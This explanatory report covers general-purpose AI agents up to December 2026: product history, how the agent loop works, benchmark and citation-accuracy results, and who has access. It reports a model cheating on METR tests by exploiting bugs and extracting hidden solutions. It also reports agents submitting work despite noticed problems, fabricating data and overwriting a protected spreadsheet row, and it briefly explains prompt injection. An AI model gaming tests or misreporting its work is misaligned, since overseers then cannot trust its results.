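# General-purpose AI agents: access to capabilities, safety and competition

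## What are bundled AI agents, and how did separate tools become one product?

A general-purpose AI agent is a software product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It can search the web, fill in forms, write and run code, read and send email and, in some versions, pay for things. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all offer such agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first released most of these functions as separate products: a chatbot, a research tool, a tool that controlled a web browser and a tool for programmers. It started to combine them in July 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and its rivals let their combined products keep working while the user was away.

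### Basic terms

An agent is a product in which a model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. The model is the trained AI system that produces the agent's text and decisions. By itself, a model only turns input into output. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions (such as a web search or a browser) that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. The company that offers the agent to users is its provider.

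One model can run in several products. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, on the model GPT-6 Astra, which subscribers could also select in Codex, the company's coding product. Models and products are easy to confuse because they often have the same or similar names. Gemini is the name of a family of Google models and, since October 2026, of a Google workplace agent, while Meta's agent Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark.

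A bundled agent is a general assistant that combines conversation, research, browser control, code execution and access to the user's accounts. An always-on agent is a bundled agent that keeps working, or starts work unprompted, while the user is away. Computer use means operating software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A connector lets an agent read or act in another service, such as an email account; OpenAI now packages connectors in what it calls plugins. Deep research is a mode in which a model searches and reads many sources over minutes or hours, then writes a cited report.

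Suppose someone's electricity contract is about to run out. A plain chatbot can explain the difference between a fixed and a variable tariff and suggest what to look for, but the customer has to do the rest. A deep research tool can read the suppliers' pages and return a comparison with citations, but it can't find out how much electricity the household used last year, because that figure is behind a login. A tool that only controls a browser can open the account once the customer has logged in and fill in a new supplier's sign-up form, but it is poor at comparing tariffs.

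A bundled agent can do the whole errand. It finds the old bills through a connector to the customer's email, collects current prices, runs the calculation in code and fills in the form. Before submitting the form, it asks the customer to approve that particular action, which is called a confirmation. The customer's earlier decision to let the agent into the mailbox is a permission, which sets what the agent can technically read or do. An always-on agent could also start the errand itself if it found the renewal notice in the inbox before the customer did.

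### Why OpenAI merged Operator and deep research

In early 2025 OpenAI offered browser control and research as separate products, Operator and deep research. On 17 July 2025 it combined them in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the two had complementary strengths. Operator could scroll, click and type on websites but could not analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could analyse and summarise but could not reach material behind a login or use a site's controls to refine its results. OpenAI also found that many of the requests users gave Operator were better suited to deep research.

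This account comes from the company's own launch announcement, and a company is unlikely to discuss its commercial motives there. The technical argument is still sound. For the electricity contract, a customer using the two separate products would have had to copy the usage figure from Operator to deep research by hand, then copy the recommendation back to Operator.

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published report on the merged product's tests, risks and safeguards, lists the product's components. Multi-step research and report writing came from deep research, and the remote visual browser came from Operator. OpenAI added a terminal, where the agent could type commands and run code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. The agent also had a text-only browser for simpler lookups. All of these tools ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file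 from a website, change it with a terminal command and look at the result in the browser without losing track of the task.

The first version was more restricted than that list suggests. Connectors let the agent read and summarise an inbox, but before it could act on the site itself, the user had to take over the browser and log in. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent as a precaution against attackers who might extract its contents. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused if the user stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported a cap of 40 messages a month on the Plus plan and 400 on the more expensive Pro plan. Deep research stayed in the menu as a separate choice because it still gave longer and more detailed answers by default.

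### From agentic browsers to always-on agents

Other products in 2025 put the agent inside the web browser. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this with Comet, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Atlas, released on 21 October 2025. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, described Atlas as an attempt to make ChatGPT the place where people start online. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, even with a free account, but agent mode was a preview for paying customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*).

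Atlas lasted less than ten months. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it was moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August as the last day. The successor, ChatGPT Work, launched the same day as the announcement, according to *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار*, the Persian edition of OpenAI's release notes. Work is an agent for longer jobs that researches, works across connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and websites. A new desktop app, also released on 9 July, put ordinary chat, Work and Codex side by side.

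Up to this point the user had normally set each job going, though there were exceptions. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task every Monday, and a feature called Pulse sent some subscribers daily updates. In September 2026 unprompted work became the main selling point. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, a date given by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent with its own cloud computer and browser that continues after the user closes the app and makes suggestions nobody asked for, such as turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list. (Meta also made large claims for its security design, which need separate examination.)

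OpenAI responded three weeks later by launching Dots at its developer conference on 29 September, Business Standard reported. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each "dot" has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot can also hand work to two other OpenAI agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. By then, Muse and Dots also had a rival in Grok Bot, according to *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot* (Blake, 2026). Grok Bot shares its name with the Grok models of Elon Musk's xAI.

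Google and Anthropic followed in October, both targeting office work. Google's new agent is named Gemini. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) describes a "universal agent" that writes and runs code, works in Gmail, Slack and Microsoft 365, and creates temporary "sub-agents" that can work together toward a goal over several days. Google also markets a second product, Gemini Spark, as a round-the-clock personal agent.

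Anthropic released Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for testers. The Indian Express reports that Duet sends users a morning briefing drawn from their email, calendar and other apps, can check those accounts every few hours, and contacts them only when something needs approval or attention. The newspaper judged it less capable than Muse or Dots at personal errands such as booking a table.

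### What is on offer in December 2026

Most recently, on 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 Plus plan and to subscribers in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Neither Muse nor Claude Duet was available in Europe then, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026).

| Product | Launch | Main tools | Runs unprompted? | Price tier | Source |
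|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | Research, browser, files, connected apps, document and website creation | On a schedule, or when a connected app changes, if the user has set this up | Plus ($20 a month) and above on web and mobile | OpenAI; PYMNTS |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | Cloud computer with browser, connected apps, payment | Yes | Free, with paid plans for heavier use; US only | Meta; Faisal |
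| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | Cloud computer with browser, 4,000+ apps, Codex and ChatGPT Work | Yes | Plus ($20 a month) and above; for individuals, $100 and above before 2 December | Keverenge; OpenAI; PYMNTS |
| Gemini workplace agent (Google) | October 2026 | Code, image and media creation, Google apps, Slack, Microsoft 365 | Works for days on tasks that users delegate | Workplace product; CBS News gives no price | CBS News |
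| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October 2026 | Cloud computer with browser, 6,000+ apps, app building, payment | Yes | No extra charge on Pro and Max plans; US waitlist at launch | The Indian Express; Faisal |

Several of the earlier product names are gone. OpenAI planned to close the Operator site a few weeks after the July 2025 merger. In June 2026, it began withdrawing Pulse and moved Pulse's proactive updates into scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates.

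The fate of ChatGPT agent is less clear, but OpenAI most likely let ChatGPT Work take its place without ever formally retiring it. OpenAI has marked the agent's 2025 launch post as outdated. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, subscribers complained that the option had vanished, and one found that a search for ChatGPT agent now led to the page for ChatGPT Work. Yet OpenAI's release notes from June to November 2026 contain no notice of the agent's end, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still described the product in September.

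The replacement was a step back for some users. One subscriber on the forum wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but got stuck when the site required a login, a weakness deep research had also had. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI added signed-in browsing to Work on the Plus and Pro plans. The suggested uses included choosing and signing up for utilities in a new apartment, which is nearly the same task as the electricity errand above.

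### More tools, more autonomy and better models

A company can improve an agent by giving it more tools, letting it do more on its own, or using a more capable model. Launches often combine all three, which makes their effects easy to confuse. OpenAI's smaller updates in the second half of 2026 made these changes one at a time.

On 13 November Dots gained a tool, ChatGPT Wallet, which let a dot pay for a hotel room as well as find one. This barely increased the dot's autonomy, because the user still had to review each purchase and authorise it with a face or fingerprint scan. The update of 25 August increased autonomy without adding access to new services. ChatGPT Work could already read Gmail and Slack, and the update let a task start by itself when a Gmail message arrived or someone posted in a Slack channel. On 17 November OpenAI offered two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in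 Work and Codex, and announced no new tools or permissions with them.

Autonomy covers who starts the work, how long the agent continues alone, and how often it stops to ask. The December update to Dots changed only how often it asks. PYMNTS quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot is now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still checks before important actions.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it reported a score of 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. That was 17.4 percentage points above deep research. But the merged product also ran on a new model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from bundling.

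The same post includes a cleaner comparison on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 spreadsheet-editing problems. ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%, and the same agent scored 45.5% when OpenAI let it edit the spreadsheet files directly. Humans scored 71.3%. OpenAI ran the test itself and used different office software from the original benchmark, but the change in software shifted an older model's score by only about 1.5 points.

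Risks divide along the same lines. OpenAI put its strictest biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent, citing the model's increased capabilities. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads is written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. OpenAI warned in the system card that such an attack could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had access to more tools at once. Autonomy affects the safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI relied on users to watch the agent on sensitive sites and interrupt it when something went wrong, but an always-on agent does much of its work when nobody is watching.

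## How does a bundled agent carry out a task, and how reliably?

A bundled agent works in a loop. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the result before picking again. Agents can complete many short tasks this way, but they still fail at most long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks, most of which take a person over an hour, and the best agent completed about one in five.

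### One booking, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a room in Leeds for a 20-person meeting on 14 January, check the quotes already in her email, and book and pay for the best room under £900 including lunch.

The software gives the model this request, a list of the tools it can call, and any notes the product has kept from earlier tasks (its memory). Developers call this text the model's context. The model answers with a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "quote". The software runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The software repeats this until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or the user stops it.

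The booking might go like this:

1. The model writes a plan: read the quotes, compare the totals, check that the rooms are free, book and pay. From memory it adds something the user did not type, that one colleague uses a wheelchair.
2. Through the email connector it finds three quotes. Mill House charges £640 for the room plus £14 a head for lunch. Station Hotel charges £42 a head for everything. The City Library charges £720 with lunch, before 20% value-added tax.
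3. In the terminal it runs a short calculation. The totals are £920 for Mill House, £840 for Station Hotel and £864 for the library, so Mill House is over budget despite its low room price.
4. In the browser it opens Station Hotel's booking page and finds that the room seats only 16. The model drops the hotel, revises the plan and opens the library's page, which lists a step-free room for 24 that is free on the day.
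5. It fills in the library's form and asks the user to confirm the payment of £864.
6. After paying, it opens the booking confirmation, compares the date, headcount and price with the request, and puts the meeting in the user's calendar.

A script written in advance would probably have booked the hotel or stopped with an error. The agent could change its plan because the seat limit entered its context before the model chose the next action. Anything else on the venue's page, including a prompt injection, enters the context in the same way.

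Sub-agents are extra runs of a model, each with its own context. Three of them could check the three venues' websites at the same time, which is faster and keeps the main agent's context short. But the main agent normally sees only their summaries, so if one summary leaves out the hotel's 16-seat limit, the main agent may book the hotel.

A scheduled run helps when the task has to wait. If the library hasn't sent its quote yet, the agent can stop, then start again the next morning or when the email arrives. It resumes from what it saved, so it loses any requirement it didn't save.

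The agent can often do the same step in several ways. OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT agent reading a calendar through a direct software link rather than in one of its browsers. The user could interrupt at any point to change the instructions, and the agent would continue from where it was.

### How deep research works

Deep research uses the same loop, mostly with search and reading tools, and ends with a report. Researchers have tested these products with questions such as "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?" An agent might handle that question as follows.

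The agent first splits the question into parts, such as models of rainfall and rivers, models of groundwater, and how widely hydrologists use each one. It searches for each part and opens the most promising pages. It adjusts its search based on what it reads. For example, a review article may name a flood model that the first search missed, so the agent searches for that model too. It may also drop a part of the question that turns out not to matter. When it has enough material, or reaches a limit on time or cost, it writes the report with citations beside its statements.

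The citations can be wrong even if the search went well. The model can write something it learned in training and cite a retrieved page that only covers the same subject, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that a sentence comes from the page cited beside it.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by putting 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. There were 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers used AI to split each answer into single statements and judge whether each listed source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 judgments.

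The paper calculates citation accuracy as the share of citations that support their statement. It also calculates the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support, whether or not the statement has a citation. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 57%. One of its six relevant statements is unsupported, or 17%.

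The table gives results from 27 August 2025 for five deep research products. The last row shows GPT-5 with ordinary web search for comparison.

| Product | Statements per answer | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
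| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 0.2 | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Citation accuracy alone can make a product look more reliable than it is. Perplexity's citation accuracy was 58%, but it gave only about six citations per answer, and its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. GPT-5's deep research did far better than GPT-5 with ordinary search, so the extra searching and reading probably helped. But the deep research reports were so long that a typical one still contained roughly 15 relevant statements without support.

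These percentages are approximate. When human annotators repeated 100 of the support judgments, their answers correlated with the AI judge's at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The default judge was GPT-5, the model behind the best-scoring product, which may have raised that product's score. The gaps between products are probably too wide to be due entirely to judging errors. But the audit is more than a year old, and companies have changed their models since, so it doesn't measure how accurate today's products are.

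*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources contradict each other. A log of the pages an agent visited doesn't show which passage supports which sentence. Without such links, a reader who needs to rely on a claim has to search the cited page for the evidence.

### What combining the tools added

As with BrowseComp, most of OpenAI's launch figures for ChatGPT agent don't show how much of the improvement came from bundling and how much from a new model. For example, on FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, ChatGPT agent scored 27.4%, well ahead of OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o4-mini. According to a footnote in the launch post, the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens (small chunks of text) per answer. The older models could run Python scripts but had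 no browser or terminal, and were limited to 100,000 tokens.

Some of the gains required no new tools. ChatGPT agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 41.6% to 44.4% when OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at each question and kept the one with the highest self-reported confidence.

The SpreadsheetBench result is better evidence that a suitable tool helps, but an agent with several tools can also pick the wrong one. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* involved adding approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5, which did most of its work through code and files, changed the workbook's underlying data and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which used code and the visible screen about equally, kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. MiniMax M3, the model that wavered most between approaches, scored zero on 45% of all tasks. These figures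 don't show that wavering caused the failures, because XLANG Lab ran each model only once for this analysis and weaker models may both waver and fail more.

### Full completion and partial credit

Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark typically take a person about two minutes, and an agent either passes or fails each one. Claude Opus 4.8 passes 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of that benchmark. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts to bank charges and finding an employee's details in an old report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain.

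OSWorld 2.0 has two scoring rules. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which give it a score between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes the rules out. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N:

- Partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

An agent that scores 0.9 on every task therefore gets 90% partial credit and 0% full completion. In the Leeds booking, reserving the right room on the wrong day might earn most of the partial credit but would leave the user without a room for the meeting.

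These were the best results for three leading models in June 2026. The first three columns of figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the last is the cost per attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 | about $185 |
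| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 | about $195 |

GPT-5.5 got slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished clearly fewer tasks. The 83.5% from the older benchmark counts only complete successes, so the comparable figure here is 20.6%, not 54.8%.

Two scores may not be comparable, even under the same scoring rule, if they cover different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* reports results on an 82-task subset of OSWorld 2.0 that runs offline, so they shouldn't be ranked with results on all 108 tasks.

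Agents completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model that XLANG Lab compared by task length finished one that takes over 163 minutes. Even among tasks that people can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard.

One reason agents fail is that a page can change between the screenshot and the click. In one travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up that a person could easily close keeps moving across the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved.

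XLANG Lab concluded that basic clicking and typing were no longer the main problem. Agents more often lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or failed to check their work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) found that clicking errors still mattered. Its benchmark scores more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Both findings can be true, because an agent that clicks accurately most of the time can still fail some tasks because of a misplaced click.

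The June results predate GPT-6 Astra, the model on which OpenAI launched Dots, and current agents probably do better. They still don't match people on long tasks. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents fell significantly short of human performance on a benchmark published on 27 November 2026, which covers computers, phones and the web.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

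METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

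The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Errands such as booking a venue are a different kind of work. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, so a software horizon of several hours is a poor guide to how long an errand an agent can manage.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Estimating an agent's horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best agents were failing fewer and fewer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it's getting harder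 to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the tests and extracting hidden solutions. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

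METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

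For the update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the Leeds booking, a program could check the price and the number of seats, but deciding whether the room suits the meeting takes judgment.

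Agents succeed less often in everyday work than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The figures for March were 23% and 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

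In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes from OpenAI's own data, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes from Google's. On METR's tasks the 80% horizon had reached four hours by early 2026. Part of this gap arises because METR estimates task length by timing people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it could be up to ten times faster. But this can't explain the whole gap, which Naam puts at more than 30-fold using projected horizons for current models. Real assignments are also vaguer than test tasks, and their results are harder to check.

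### How errors build up

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 200-step task about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). To complete a 200-step task nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

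This formula seems to fit the OSWorld results. If an agent succeeds at each step 99.4% of the time, the formula predicts that it will finish about 83% of 30-step tasks and 15% of 318-step tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps, and leading agents finish 79–83% of them. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time, and it finished 13.9% of the tasks.

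But the formula stops fitting when the same model works differently. Once Opus 4.7 could send several actions together, it averaged 597 tool calls per task. The formula predicts that it would then finish about 3% of the tasks, but it finished 18.2%, so the number of actions clearly doesn't decide whether a task succeeds.

One problem with the formula is that failures cluster in particular tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result for about 3% of tasks. An agent that fails because it can't close a moving pop-up will probably fail again on the next try.

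Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, catching and fixing half of those errors raises its chance of completing 200 steps from 13% to 37%. Fixing nine in ten raises it to 82%. Better checking could help a great deal, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and some submitted their work despite noticing a problem.

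An uncorrected error can also spoil later steps that the agent carries out perfectly. In the purchase-order task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors. Once the agent had made an early decision part of its plan, it often kept that decision despite the new information.

The same could happen in the Leeds booking. Suppose the model overlooks the words "a head" in Mill House's quote and records lunch as £14 for the whole group. Mill House then appears to be the cheapest venue, at £654. If its payment page shows the full £920, the agent could notice the mistake and go back to the quotes. If Mill House takes only the room charge in advance and bills for lunch afterwards, the page doesn't reveal the mistake. The agent asks the user to confirm a booking that seems well within budget, and its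 final check passes because it compares the price with its own wrong total.

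## Who can use bundled agents, and which barriers do they remove?

People in most of the world can now get a bundled agent for $20 a month. Without one, they would need technical skill and a separate arrangement for each tool to put the same tools together themselves. Yet far fewer people use agents than chatbots. In September 2026, OpenAI's agent products Codex and ChatGPT Work had about 3% as many weekly users as ChatGPT.

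### Country, plan and price

Someone who assembles an agent needs a model, software that runs the model's tool calls, a browser the software can control and a connection to each account the agent will use. If one part isn't sold in their country, they can often substitute another. A provider sells a bundled agent whole, so people outside its markets can't get any part of it. When OpenAI launched Dots, it required users to be at least 18 and excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It dropped the regional exclusion on 2 December. But Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) notes that ChatGPT Wallet still works only for US subscribers, so a dot could find a room in Leeds for a subscriber outside the US but couldn't pay for it through Wallet.

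The table shows what ChatGPT's personal plans offered in late 2026. The Go price comes from Neowin's *ChatGPT Go goes global* and dates from January.

| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | No Dots; no ChatGPT Work on web or mobile |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | No Dots; no ChatGPT Work on web or mobile |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Dots and ChatGPT Work |
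| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra | Dots and ChatGPT Work with larger allowances; the $500 plan adds a faster Astra service |

Subscribers pay a flat fee for use up to a limit, while people who build their own agent on a commercial model usually pay for every step. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one attempt at a long office task cost between $26 and $72, which is more than a month of Plus. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents on office documents, lists usage-based costs of $2,200 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and subscription costs of $200 for Comet and $100 for Atlas. These totals cover different amounts of testing, so they don't show whether subscribing or paying by use is cheaper per task.

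Providers have launched agents on expensive plans, then quickly made them available for less. Perplexity first offered Comet to its $200-a-month subscribers and some people on a waiting list, then opened it to everyone twelve weeks later. OpenAI extended Dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan after nine weeks.

### Skill and time

Someone has to install a home-made agent, connect it to a model and repair it when a part changes, whereas the user of a bundled agent describes the task in ordinary language. OpenAI told customers on a help page that ChatGPT agent required no technical skills. It has since announced the product's withdrawal on the same page.

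People still found the early products hard to use. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to try typical tasks on Operator and on Manus, another general-purpose agent. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations, and the agents were hard to collaborate with because they monitored their own work poorly. Both products have since changed or gone, but users still need to be able to check an agent's work. The organiser of the Leeds meeting can use an agent without knowing what a terminal is, but she has to notice that £654 can't cover a room and lunch for 20 people.

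Agents save the most time on work that nobody has to check closely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on computer tasks from a wide range of occupations. The agents took 88–97% less time and cost 90–96% less. At that speed, an hour of human work takes an agent about two to seven minutes. However, the agents' work was worse, and they sometimes made up data or misused tools. If the user needs half an hour to check the result, that uses up more than half of the time saved.

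Those savings come from using an agent, bundled or not. Bundling adds a smaller saving because the user no longer has to transfer results between tools.

### Accounts and safeguards

One of the harder parts of building an agent used to be connecting it to one's own data. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking AI systems to other software, has made this easier for developers, as Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*. For users of a bundled agent, the provider has already done most of this work. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that Dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. A dot can also sign in to websites with passwords saved in the user's password manager.

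The agent makes users' existing access to data easier to use, but doesn't give them a right to data they couldn't already see. An employee with access to a company's sales records therefore gains more from a connector than someone whose accounts hold little of value.

Users also have reasons to keep some of this barrier. In November 2026 the Singapore government advised people not to connect agents to banking, government or healthcare accounts, and not to give them passwords, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents*. Anyone who follows that advice can't use agents for some of the errands that providers advertise.

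A provider's safeguards limit access in two places. The model can refuse a request, and the surrounding software can stop and ask for confirmation. People who build their own agent on a closed model still face the refusals, but they decide whether to include the confirmations.

Bundled agents differ in whether they pause for the user's approval. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet ran on its own once the user had started it.

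OpenAI reserves some models, including certain cybersecurity models and GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, for people it has approved. Even people with the money and technical skill to use these models need that approval. In October 2026, OpenAI invited laboratories at US universities to apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for a year, but the laboratories need separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind.

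### How many people use agents?

| Product | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | September and December 2026 | People who use it in a week |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million | 29 September 2026 | People who use either in a week |
| ChatGPT subscriptions | Over 100 million | 2 December 2026 | Paying consumers and business users together |
| Muse | Over 10 million | November 2026 | Downloads since the September launch |

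These are all company figures or press reports of them, and no outside body has audited them. Business Standard reports that Codex had about 5 million weekly users in June, so the rise to 35 million is partly due to adding a second product, ChatGPT Work.

The 100 million figure combines personal subscriptions with business seats, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It equals about one in twelve weekly users. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so OpenAI doesn't offer them Dots.

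Muse's downloads cannot be compared with weekly users, because some people download an app and never open it. *Not a-Muse-d!* in The Straits Times reports Meta's disclosure that about a quarter of people who set up an account return each day. If all 10 million downloads had led to accounts, Muse would have about 2.5 million daily users.

Agent users may soon be harder to count separately. OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, as Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*. After that, someone could use an agent without having chosen to.

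### Having an agent and using it

Price explains only part of why fewer people use agents than chatbots. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied who used Codex in the 28 days before 11 June 2026. Codex started as a coding tool, but people also use it to write documents and analyse data. OpenAI had opened it to Free and Go users earlier in the year, but fewer than 1% of people active on personal ChatGPT or Codex accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of people with accounts through an organisation and almost all of OpenAI's staff.

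OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters show how quickly use of an agent can grow without any change in access. In January 2026 they hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they generated with OpenAI's tools, and within another month about 75%. The difference was that people around them showed them what to do with it, during a period when OpenAI ran training sessions and encouraged every department to adopt it. Other employers shouldn't expect the same speed, because OpenAI's staff have unlimited free use and work with the people who build the product.

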